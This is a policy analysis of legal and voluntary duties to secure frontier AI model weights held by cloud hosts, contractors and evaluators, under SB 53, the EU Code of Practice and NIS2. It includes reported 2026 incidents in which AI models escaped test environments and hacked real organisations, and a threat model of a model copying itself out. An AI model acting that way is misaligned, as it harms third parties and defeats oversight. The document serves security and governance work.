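SB 53 turns some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Under the statutory text that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must have a framework that applies to its own models and describes how it approaches a list of topics, including securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

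California mainly requires developers to disclose how they secure weights, and they must then comply with what they publish. It doesn't set a security level or list the attackers a developer must stop, so a developer could meet the requirement by describing modest security and then providing it.

The topic on weights doesn't distinguish between copies on the developer's machines and copies elsewhere. OpenAI's models remain OpenAI's when Amazon runs them, so the natural reading is that OpenAI's framework should cover those copies too. But under that reading, OpenAI could comply with a general description of its security, without describing each host separately. The duty falls on the developer, so Amazon must have a framework for its own frontier models if it is large enough to qualify, but not for Claude or GPT.

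OpenAI's sentence about hosting infrastructure is vague, and in a voluntary policy it would offer little more than reassurance. But OpenAI has designated the document as its SB 53 framework, so California could argue that OpenAI is in breach if nobody inspects the data centres that hold its weights. OpenAI could reply that the sentence covers only its own buildings, or that the host's inspections are enough. It could also change the wording, but it promises to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

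The compliance documents are not always more informative than the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's compliance document gives more detail about encryption, hosting and contractors but omits supplier vetting. Anthropic's public summary of its compliance framework covers weight protection in half a sentence.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach, so it will probably lead developers to disclose more and is less likely to create a separate security duty for the companies that host their models.

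## What the EU Code requires when someone else holds the weights

The EU Code makes a developer that signs it (a "Signatory") responsible for protecting its model weights until it publishes or deletes them. This almost certainly includes copies on a cloud host's machines, but the Code doesn't mention cloud hosts or require Signatories to write its security duties into contracts with them. A Signatory must ensure that the host protects the weights to the level the Code requires, but has to work out how to get the host to do so.

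The words "cloud" and "supplier" don't occur in the full text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. "Contractors" occurs once, in a measure on background checks. "Third parties" occurs several times, mostly referring to outsiders who report incidents or repeat the developer's tests, and never to anyone who holds its weights. The Code comes closest to mentioning hosts in an appendix on security measures, which refers to "all devices and locations" where weights are stored and to "systems hosting model parameters".

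### Rented data centres

The main duty is in Commitment 6. Signatories must implement adequate cybersecurity "for their models and their physical infrastructure", so that the risks from theft and from unauthorised access or release are acceptable. A developer could argue that a data centre it rents from Microsoft is Microsoft's infrastructure, so the duty does not cover it.

This argument probably fails. The weights in that building are still the developer's model, and Commitment 6 covers the model as well as the infrastructure. The AI Act is clearer than the Code on this point. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model", which defines the infrastructure by its use, regardless of who owns it. A recital to the Act mentions securing servers as one way to provide this protection.

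The Code is meant to help developers comply with Article 55, and its recitals call for reading every commitment with the aim of reducing systemic risk in mind. Reading the Code to exclude rented data centres would work against both aims. The Code's opening objectives also state that following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), so a Signatory that won the argument about the word "their" could still be in breach of Article 55.

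The duty lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. Ending a contract with a host doesn't end the duty, so the developer still has to protect any backup the former host keeps.

The duty does not cover some copies held by hosts. Commitment 6 exempts a model if an openly downloadable model is more capable, so old versions of Claude and GPT will become exempt as open models improve, even if a host still runs them. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to EU Reporter (2025). The later deadline applies to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but not to GPT-6 Astra.

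### The attackers a Signatory must plan for

Under Measure 6.1, each Signatory sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. The Goal must cover at least "non-state external threats" and "insider threats", because the measure lists them after the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. It must also cover any other attackers the Signatory expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

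The glossary describes the external attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target organisation.

Insider threats are hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources". The examples include senior management, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated their target, and a model that copies itself out of the organisation's systems. Accidental leaks also count as insider threats.

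Classifying a host's technician as an insider brings him within the Code's scope, whereas it could take him out of scope under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The Code's glossary refers to "disgruntled employees" without specifying whose, though the phrase most naturally suggests the Signatory's own. But a technician who can reach the weights has access to the developer's most sensitive resource, so he fits the main part of the definition.

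A developer might reply that the technician belongs to neither group, because he doesn't work for the developer and isn't an external attacker without existing access. The developer would then have to explain why it doesn't expect an attack from someone who can reach its weights. The Code is also supposed to be read in light of its purpose, which makes it unlikely to leave out someone with that access, so it probably covers the technician.

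The Code is less clear on whether the Goal must cover a host's executives who order a theft, as in Habryka's scenario. It must if "senior management" includes the host's managers. Otherwise, the developer has to plan for such an attack only if it expects one, because a host with far more than ten people and €1 million exceeds the minimum external attacker. Even Habryka thought an attempt unlikely, so a developer could plausibly say it doesn't expect one.

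### From SL3 to a self-defined goal

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would have required signatories to reach at least RAND's SL3, the security level for defending against criminal syndicates and insiders, or an equivalent. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared that draft's safety and security measures with what leading developers already did or promised.

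The final version replaced SL3 with a Security Goal that each Signatory writes for itself. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a Signatory can compare its measures against. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, concludes that the appropriate security measures "will depend on" the Goal.

The Code no longer uses the term SL3, but a Signatory still can't set a Goal much below that level. The glossary's description of external attackers closely follows RAND's description of the attackers SL3 should stop, and RAND's SL3 also covers insiders.

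But the final version makes a host's security harder to check. Under the draft, an auditor could have compared it with RAND's published benchmarks for SL3. Now the auditor first needs the Signatory's Security Goal, which is in the Model Report for the AI Office. If the Signatory has to publish a summary of that report, the summary need only describe the security measures at a high level.

### A model in a rented data centre

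Suppose a Signatory serves its model from a rented data centre but runs the serving software itself, as Anthropic does for Claude on Azure. The host owns the machines, employs the technicians, and controls the software that divides the machines among customers.

Appendix 4.2 sets six objectives for protecting "unreleased model parameters" and lists a measure for each. "Unreleased" almost certainly means unpublished, because Commitment 6 applies until the weights are available for download. The objectives therefore cover models that are already on sale, as long as their weights are unpublished.

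| Objective | What the developer can do alone | What needs the host |
|---|---|---|
| Account for all copies | Keep a secure registry of devices and locations | Disclose any backups or other copies it makes |
| Prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices | Control access to its own software and set alerts | Control its administrators and the physical disks |
| Protect weights in transport and storage | Encrypt them before sending them | Supply machines with a chip that stores the keys securely |
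| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decrypt them only into temporary memory | Make sure its own software doesn't save that memory to disk |
| Prevent unauthorised access during use | Check attestation before releasing the keys | Install and enable confidential computing hardware |
| Prevent unauthorised physical access | Negotiate a right to inspect | Restrict entry and inspect the site regularly |

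Encryption in transport and storage is the objective the developer comes closest to meeting alone. If it encrypts the weights before they leave its systems, the host receives a file it can't read. But the host's machine needs the decryption keys to run the model, and the Code's listed measure is to store them on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that in this case belongs to the host.

The registry can include only the copies the developer knows about, and a cloud's software may make backups automatically. The software may also save a machine's memory to disk when it pauses the machine, which would defeat the objective of decrypting weights only into temporary memory.

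The objective on copying has a gap because the Code doesn't define "unmanaged". A host may manage its administrator's laptop even though the developer doesn't. If the laptop then counts as managed, the administrator could copy the weights to it without setting off the alert the Code calls for. The copying would still be unauthorised, but the developer might never learn of it.

Protection during use is the hardest of the six, because whoever controls the machine can normally read a running model's weights. The Code's measure is confidential computing "as appropriate". That qualifier applies to the measure but not to the objective of preventing unauthorised access. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk, which is a stricter test than the developer's convenience. A developer running the model in its own building might justify going without confidential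 computing by citing its rules for staff. The case for confidential computing is stronger at a host, where the developer would have to rely on rules that another company writes and enforces.

Only the host can restrict entry to the building. Such restrictions matter even for machines with confidential computing, given the physical attacks that researchers published in 2025. OpenAI promises access controls and inspections for "hosting infrastructure", which suggests it accepts that the objective applies to hosting.

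A developer can do even less on its own if the host also runs the serving software, as Amazon does for Claude in Bedrock. Anthropic has no access to the accounts that hold its model, so it can't set alerts there or control how the software decrypts the weights. It has to rely on Amazon's actions and reports to meet most of the objectives.

### Access, background checks and assurance

Appendix 4.3 limits access to the weights while a model is running. The Signatory must authorise only the software and "persons" that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the permissions at least every six months. "Persons" includes the host's engineers, even if the Signatory doesn't employ them, so they need authorisation too. The Signatory can manage permissions for its own serving software, but only the host knows which of its administrators can access the machine that software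 runs on.

The Signatory must also reduce the risk of theft through software interfaces, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Anthropic reported such a limit only for its own systems. A Signatory whose host has no such limit needs another way to achieve this objective.

The Code mentions contractors only in Appendix 4.4, which calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control access. A cloud company is arguably a contractor, but the checks are meant to stop hostile people from gaining "work-related access with the Signatory". An Amazon technician works for Amazon rather than the developer, so this measure probably doesn't cover him. The appendix also requires protection against insider threats in general, so if the technician counts as an insider, the developer needs some protection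 against him. Amazon's own background checks would be an obvious part of that protection.

Under Appendix 4.5, Signatories must obtain assurance that their security meets the Goal. The measures include frequent simulated attacks on network and physical access, tests of staff integrity, and tools that detect intrusions on "all networks and devices". A developer that rents a data centre needs the host's permission for much of this. For example, it can't test physical access to a Microsoft building unless Microsoft agrees.

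An independent security review would be especially useful at a host, but the Code calls for one only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a strong security team could therefore decide that it doesn't need a review, even though that team may be unable to see how the host runs its machines.

### Replacing a listed measure

A Signatory must achieve the objectives in Appendix 4, but it may use other measures instead of the listed ones. One reason the Code gives as an example is the Signatory's "organisational context and digital infrastructure", which would easily cover running a model on another company's machines.

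For example, a developer's host might not offer confidential computing for the chips the model needs. The developer could instead ask for machines that serve only its model, a ban on remote logins by the host's staff, and cameras whose recordings go straight to the developer. It would then have to justify in its Model Report how these measures prevent unauthorised access during use. Explaining that it departed from the list because its host doesn't offer confidential computing would not be enough.

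The Model Report must also describe the Security Goal, all the security measures, and how they meet the Goal. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. This gives the AI Office a better view of security at hosts than the public gets from any of the developers' frameworks. But unlike a US defence contractor, a Signatory can replace a measure without prior approval and defend the decision afterwards.

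A Signatory may also provide the explanation after the model's release. If the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith, the Signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must send an interim report, but that report doesn't have to include the description of security measures.

A developer that adds a host after release doesn't necessarily have to report it. It must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially weakened. A badly secured host should meet that test, but the developer decides whether it does. The Code also calls for updates every six months for a developer's most capable models, unless their capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. Moving a copy to a new data centre changes neither, so the exception can still apply.

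### Whether equivalent protection follows

The best argument that the Code requires equivalent protection is that its objectives apply to the weights wherever they are. The Signatory must account for "all copies", and the Security Goal sets no lower standard for copies at a host. If a Signatory's measures stop a criminal group at its own data centre but not at a rented one, they don't meet the Goal. Signatories' freedom to use different measures is also consistent with a requirement of equivalent protection.

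A Signatory could argue that it has to secure only what it controls. Unlike the US defence clause and the EU's rules for banks, the Code has no flow-down clause specifying what a Signatory must demand of its suppliers. The Signatory could say that the drafters would have included similar terms if they had wanted it to oversee security at Amazon's data centres. It could add that Appendix 4.5 calls for assurance about "their security mitigations", and that "their" means the Signatory's own.

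The first argument is stronger on what a Signatory must achieve. The objectives call for preventing unauthorised access to the weights, with no exception for access that is hard to control, and the Signatory chose to put the weights on someone else's machines. The second argument is right that the Code requires little about how to achieve this. A Signatory doesn't need an enforceable contract with the host, an audit of it, or even a written assurance from it. Most Signatories will probably want a flow-down clause anyway, since they can't guard the host's building themselves, but a Signatory without one isn't automatically in breach.

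A Signatory that kept weights with Birch, the hypothetical host, would not meet any Security Goal the Code allows. Birch can't stop criminal groups, which are close to the weakest external attackers that a Security Goal must cover under the glossary, and its administrators could copy the weights unnoticed.

The Code doesn't specifically require the Signatory to remove the weights from Birch. Under Commitment 4, the Signatory may proceed with a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add security measures and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could comply by getting Birch to improve its security or by moving the weights elsewhere. But the Signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it has some room to conclude that the problem at Birch doesn't justify a withdrawal.

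### Who has signed, and as what

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. Meta therefore has to show its compliance with the Act in another way. Many of the smaller Signatories probably have no model covered by the Safety and Security chapter, since its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the systemic-risk rules.

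Anthropic's three main hosts have all signed the Code, but this does little to protect Claude's weights. Signing is open to "providers of general-purpose AI models", and Commitment 6 covers the Signatory's own models. Amazon has promised the EU that it will protect the models it develops, but not Claude, which it runs on its own machines. A host that substantially changed another company's model could become the provider of the modified version, but running Claude doesn't by itself make Amazon its provider.

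### When the theft happens at a host

The Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware, or reasonably suspecting, that its model is involved. The glossary's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised "access or transfer", so an administrator who opened the weights without permission could trigger this duty even without proof of copying.

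The five days start when the Signatory finds out, even if the host already knew. Suppose a thief copies a model from a host on 1 March. The host discovers the theft on 10 March and tells the Signatory on 30 March. The Signatory's report is due by 4 April, almost five weeks after the theft and 25 days after the host discovered it.

The Code doesn't require the host to tell the developer sooner. Signatories must inform third parties about any channels they have for reporting serious incidents, but a host is free not to use them. The developer's final report must include a root cause analysis. The developer would probably need the host's logs for this, but the Code gives it no right to them. The US defence clause requires such cooperation from cloud providers, whereas a Signatory has to negotiate it.

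### What the NIS2 Directive adds

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law of 2022, binds cloud and data centre companies directly. Article 21 requires them to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to the systems they use to provide their services. These measures include access control, encryption, staff security and the security of their own suppliers. Under Article 23, they must warn the national authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours.

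This fills part of the gap in the Code. A host that lets any administrator copy customers' files unnoticed, as Birch does, would probably breach NIS2 regardless of its contracts. But NIS2 requires security in proportion to the host's own risks, and the host doesn't have to adopt the developer's Security Goal or even know what it is. Security proportionate to ordinary business data might not stop ten professionals with €1 million from stealing a frontier model.

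NIS2 also doesn't guarantee that the developer hears about a theft. Hosts must notify customers, where appropriate, of significant incidents that are likely to disrupt the service. Copying a model doesn't disrupt the service, so a host could warn the authorities within a day and still argue that it didn't have to tell the developer. Those authorities are national cybersecurity bodies, which may not tell the AI Office in time to matter.

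The AI Act's duty applies to any model on the EU market, so it should cover a copy of that model held in Ohio. NIS2 probably does not cover the security of an Ohio data centre that serves only American customers, even though a thief could steal the same weights there.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's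 safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first information requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

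The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies, and these requests can lead to formal investigations, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and security, and about 20 companies got questions about copyright. She confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

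In its security questions, the Commission asked for evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital, which advises companies on AI compliance. Mondaq describes the focus as protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks". Many of the physical risks to Claude and GPT are in buildings that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a complete answer would have to cover these hosts. Public accounts of the requests don't mention hosts, and the answers are confidential.

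The AI Office's most direct way to learn how Amazon protects Claude is through Anthropic. Article 91 of the Act lets the Office demand documents from model providers to check their compliance, and these could include the security terms of Anthropic's contract with Amazon. Amazon is also a provider, but only of its own models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their security practices. The incidents show how hard it is to rely on developers' reports, though they weren't thefts of weights. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026),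 Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A developer that misses a break-in by its own system could also miss a theft of its weights from a host's data centre.

The Commission's approach to models in testing could leave another gap. An official said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development. But if the official's approach extends to weight security, the Commission might not act on a host's badly protected training site until someone had stolen the model and used it.

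An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. The letter mentions claims about computing power and test results, but a developer's claims about its host are at least as hard to check.

The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. An engineer who knew that a host was protecting weights badly could use it to report the problem to the Office directly.

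## Contractors and outside evaluators

The risk from contractors and outside evaluators depends on whether they work inside the developer's systems, study a model that stays on the developer's machines, or run their own copy. The Code has provisions for contractors and for evaluators with deep access, but very little that is specific to evaluators who hold a copy of the weights. The developers' frameworks deal mostly with contractors.

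### The three positions

A contractor who works inside the developer's systems uses accounts that the developer issues, so the developer can limit, log and cancel access much as it would for an employee. The published texts address this arrangement most directly. The Code calls for background checks on contractors who could access the weights, OpenAI screens and trains its contractors, and Anthropic recommends that developers restrict and monitor theirs.

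An evaluation firm with deep access might read a model's internal calculations, or retrain the model to test whether its safety training is hiding a dangerous capability. The firm can do both through the developer's software without receiving the weights. The main danger is then that someone misuses or steals the firm's credentials and finds a way to copy the weights.

An outside firm with its own copy of a model's weights is a third-party holder, just as a cloud host is. Such copies can leak. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Meta couldn't recall the copies that strangers had downloaded, even though it could cancel a researcher's account.

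It is unclear how far the frameworks cover an evaluator's copy of the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied its security criteria to models "deployed" in a partner's environment, and a copy sent out for testing before release is arguably not deployed. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current frameworks include a general duty to protect weights, but, as with hosts, it is unclear whether that duty extends beyond the developer's own systems.

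The Code comes closest to addressing copies held by third parties in Measure 3.5, which requires Signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. In the text Zacherl reproduces, the options include an API, "on-premise access (including transport)" and hardware that the Signatory provides. "Transport" could mean shipping the weights to the evaluator, but it more likely means paying for the evaluator's trip to the Signatory's office, since the access has to be free. Providing hardware could put a copy in the evaluator's office on a machine the Signatory owns, and the Signatory would still have to protect that copy.

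### What the Code asks of evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of the Code of Practice sets out the access a model's evaluators should get. Depending on the test, this includes the model's activations (the values it computes internally), its raw outputs, and a version with the fewest safety measures. The appendix doesn't list the weights, though "other technical details" could include them. A Signatory that grants this access must consider the risks to the model's security and "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations".

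Appendix 3.5 generally requires Signatories to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own teams. To qualify, an evaluator needs relevant expertise and "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". It must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to access.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, the duty to give evaluators access doesn't override the measure on background checks. This exception suggests that the drafters expected some evaluators to count as contractors for that measure. The Code is therefore more likely to require a background check for an evaluator's staff than for a technician at Amazon.

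These terms alone don't provide equivalent protection. Appendix 3.5 doesn't specify which attackers the protocols must stop, so "appropriate" could cover a wide range of security measures. For a five-person research group, encrypted laptops and two-factor logins may well be appropriate for testing a model over an API, but they wouldn't stop a criminal syndicate from stealing a copy of the weights.

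If the weights stay with the developer, the evaluator's weaker security may not matter much, because the developer's controls still protect the weights. If the evaluator receives a copy, Commitment 6 applies to that copy as it does to a host's. The terms on evaluators add nothing to that duty, so an evaluator could qualify under Appendix 3.5 and still not be secure enough to hold the weights.

The Code requires Signatories to document more about evaluators than about hosts. In its Model Report, a Signatory must use the qualification criteria, which include the security protocols, to explain its choice of evaluator. It must also describe the access it gave the evaluator, unless the evaluator reports this directly to the AI Office. The Code doesn't require a similar explanation for the choice of a host.

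A firm without suitable security protocols doesn't qualify as an outside evaluator. But if a Signatory searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. A developer that sets very strict security requirements could therefore end up with less outside scrutiny. This is a realistic concern, since a 2025 UK government paper cited by Hurel and colleagues found that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because of worries about security and commercial secrets.

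Appendix 3.5 also makes evaluators harder to monitor. A Signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without express permission. This protects the tests, because a developer that could read them might train its model to pass. But the developer could also use records of these inputs and outputs to detect a thief using the evaluator's account. A developer can avoid this problem by getting permission for security monitoring in the contract. An evaluator can reasonably ask that the people who train the model never see the records.

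### The RUSI study

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including people from AI developers, evaluation organisations and cybersecurity. Google supported the project. The study covers only closed models and excludes access for government regulators.

The study places a grey-box level between black-box access (answers only) and white-box access (weights included). A grey-box evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or fine-tune the model on its own data. The study also distinguishes seven types of access by what the evaluator can reach, and rates how much each contributes to various risks. Its ratings for model theft are:

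| What the evaluator can reach | Contribution to model theft |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium, because someone could train an imitation on them |
| The model's internals, to read | High, because someone could copy the weights directly |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium |
| The machines that run the model | Medium |
| System settings | Not applicable |
| Training and evaluation data | Not applicable |
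| Tools and connections to other systems | Not applicable |

"Model theft" in this table includes imitation, which doesn't involve taking the weights. The ratings are expert judgments, and the study calls them "merely indicative". Across all risks, it rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could remove safety controls or plant hidden behaviour.

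The levels measure how much an evaluator can see and do, not where the weights are. An evaluator with full white-box access could be using the developer's machines or its own, and the two cases need very different security. The study addresses this indirectly. To prevent theft, it recommends secure enclaves (a form of confidential computing) for work with weights, and environments from which nobody can export data. Both would let an evaluator study the weights without taking a copy.

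The study assigns responsibility for these technical controls to developers, and for most of the rest, such as screening staff, reviewing logs, destroying data afterwards and reporting breaches, to developers and evaluators jointly. It also recommends a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before access begins, and credentials that expire automatically. Such an assessment would make the Code's reference to appropriate protocols somewhat more concrete, though the study doesn't set a pass mark.

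Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators across the field to agree on terms for levels of access, develop shared standards for granting and revoking it, and exchange information about incidents. They note that no international standard existed when they wrote. Without one, each developer negotiates its own terms with each evaluator, and outsiders have little to compare those terms with.

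The study focuses on human attackers and human error, and mostly excludes misbehaving models. It appeared in May 2026, shortly before developers discovered failures that involved both a human mistake and a model attacking outsiders.

### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which AI developers test how well their models can hack. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged that models had reached the real internet during tests involving Irregular and then broken into other organisations' systems.

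Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic later raised its count from three incidents to four, all in tests built by Irregular.

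Meta acknowledged a similar case on 5 August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google's cases happened in May, but Google confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Gemini had entered three companies' systems and stopped each time once it identified the systems as real, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google had informed the three companies but saw no need for a public statement because the model had done no damage.

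The Irish Times also links Irregular to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which appears to be a mistake. Reuters reports that an OpenAI agent escaped in that case by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI reported a separate incident involving Irregular on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery.

None of these accounts describes a theft or exposure of weights. Anthropic states that Claude didn't copy itself out and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data, though the investigation was still under way. Tests like these don't require the evaluator to hold the weights. The model can run on the developer's servers and send commands to the evaluator's simulated network, so an open internet connection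 on that network wouldn't by itself expose the weights.

The incidents still matter for how developers check their partners. Irregular is the security company that wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic, so it would probably have met the Code's conditions on expertise and security protocols. But protocols that protect information don't necessarily stop a model from attacking outsiders, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic had verified that the test machines were offline. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't find them until late July.

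Occasional checks of the logs would probably not have found the incidents sooner. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had less than a 10% chance of finding one. Testing the internet connection before each evaluation would have taken less work and been more reliable.

Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need "the same security standard as any other system our models run in", and that vendors' infrastructure needs the same increase in monitoring and hardening. This is close to a principle of equivalent protection, but it appears in a blog post, not in Anthropic's policy. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google also worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes. Google didn't publish a standard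 that the partner must meet.

Irregular says it has fixed the known problems and plans to publish a paper on safer testing. It traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents. The Record notes that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, which could clarify some of this for Claude but not for the other developers' models.

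Better-configured tests wouldn't prevent every such incident. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Reported access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a contractor's access reportedly let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location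 from details that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

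The reports describe people using the model, not obtaining its weights, so the word "leaked" in Fortune's headline is misleading. Anthropic could stop them by closing the route they had found, but it couldn't switch off a stolen copy. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a lapse nearly inevitable. His claim that China must already have "breached" the model was a guess.

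The Code's background checks might not have applied to the contractor, because someone permitted only to use a model may be unable to access its weights. The Code's general security duty, Commitment 6, is broader. It lists "unauthorised access" separately from "model theft", so a Signatory arguably has to guard against this kind of misuse at a vendor even when the weights are safe.

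## How outside reviewers grade the frameworks on this point

Several organisations grade or compare developers' safety frameworks, but a good grade is weak evidence that a developer requires its partners to protect the weights. Reviewers work mostly from published texts and combine security with many other topics. None of the main results discussed here includes a separate score for copies held by partners.

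### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which build on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary answer, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The scores cover only the frameworks, not model cards, research papers or internal practice. The researchers published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check their judgments.

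Anthropic came first overall with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score given on each criterion would reach only 54%.

The study separately assesses the level of security a company says it must reach and the measures it describes for getting there. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for the level. Its framework aims to make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation could obtain the weights. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write that framework. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 10% because it doesn't state how much security is enough.

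Amazon scored highest on the measures, with 74%. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards Amazon uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver 0%.

These scores reward detailed descriptions of security measures, which don't necessarily mean stronger security. xAI got nothing for its measures because it hardly describes them. But in the passage METR quotes, xAI claims that its security can prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", and an auditor could at least test a cloud host against that claim. Amazon names specific encryption standards, but a host could use all of them and still have an administrator who can copy the weights.

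Nor is Amazon's 74% a grade for how well it protects Claude, because its framework covers only Amazon's own frontier models.

The companies scored worse on proving that their security is sufficient. Amazon scored highest, with 50%, for using mathematical methods to verify some of its security. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to verify that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25%. The researchers marked Anthropic down because its planned audits weren't clearly mandatory, and OpenAI because it required audits for models rated High but not for the more dangerous ones rated Critical.

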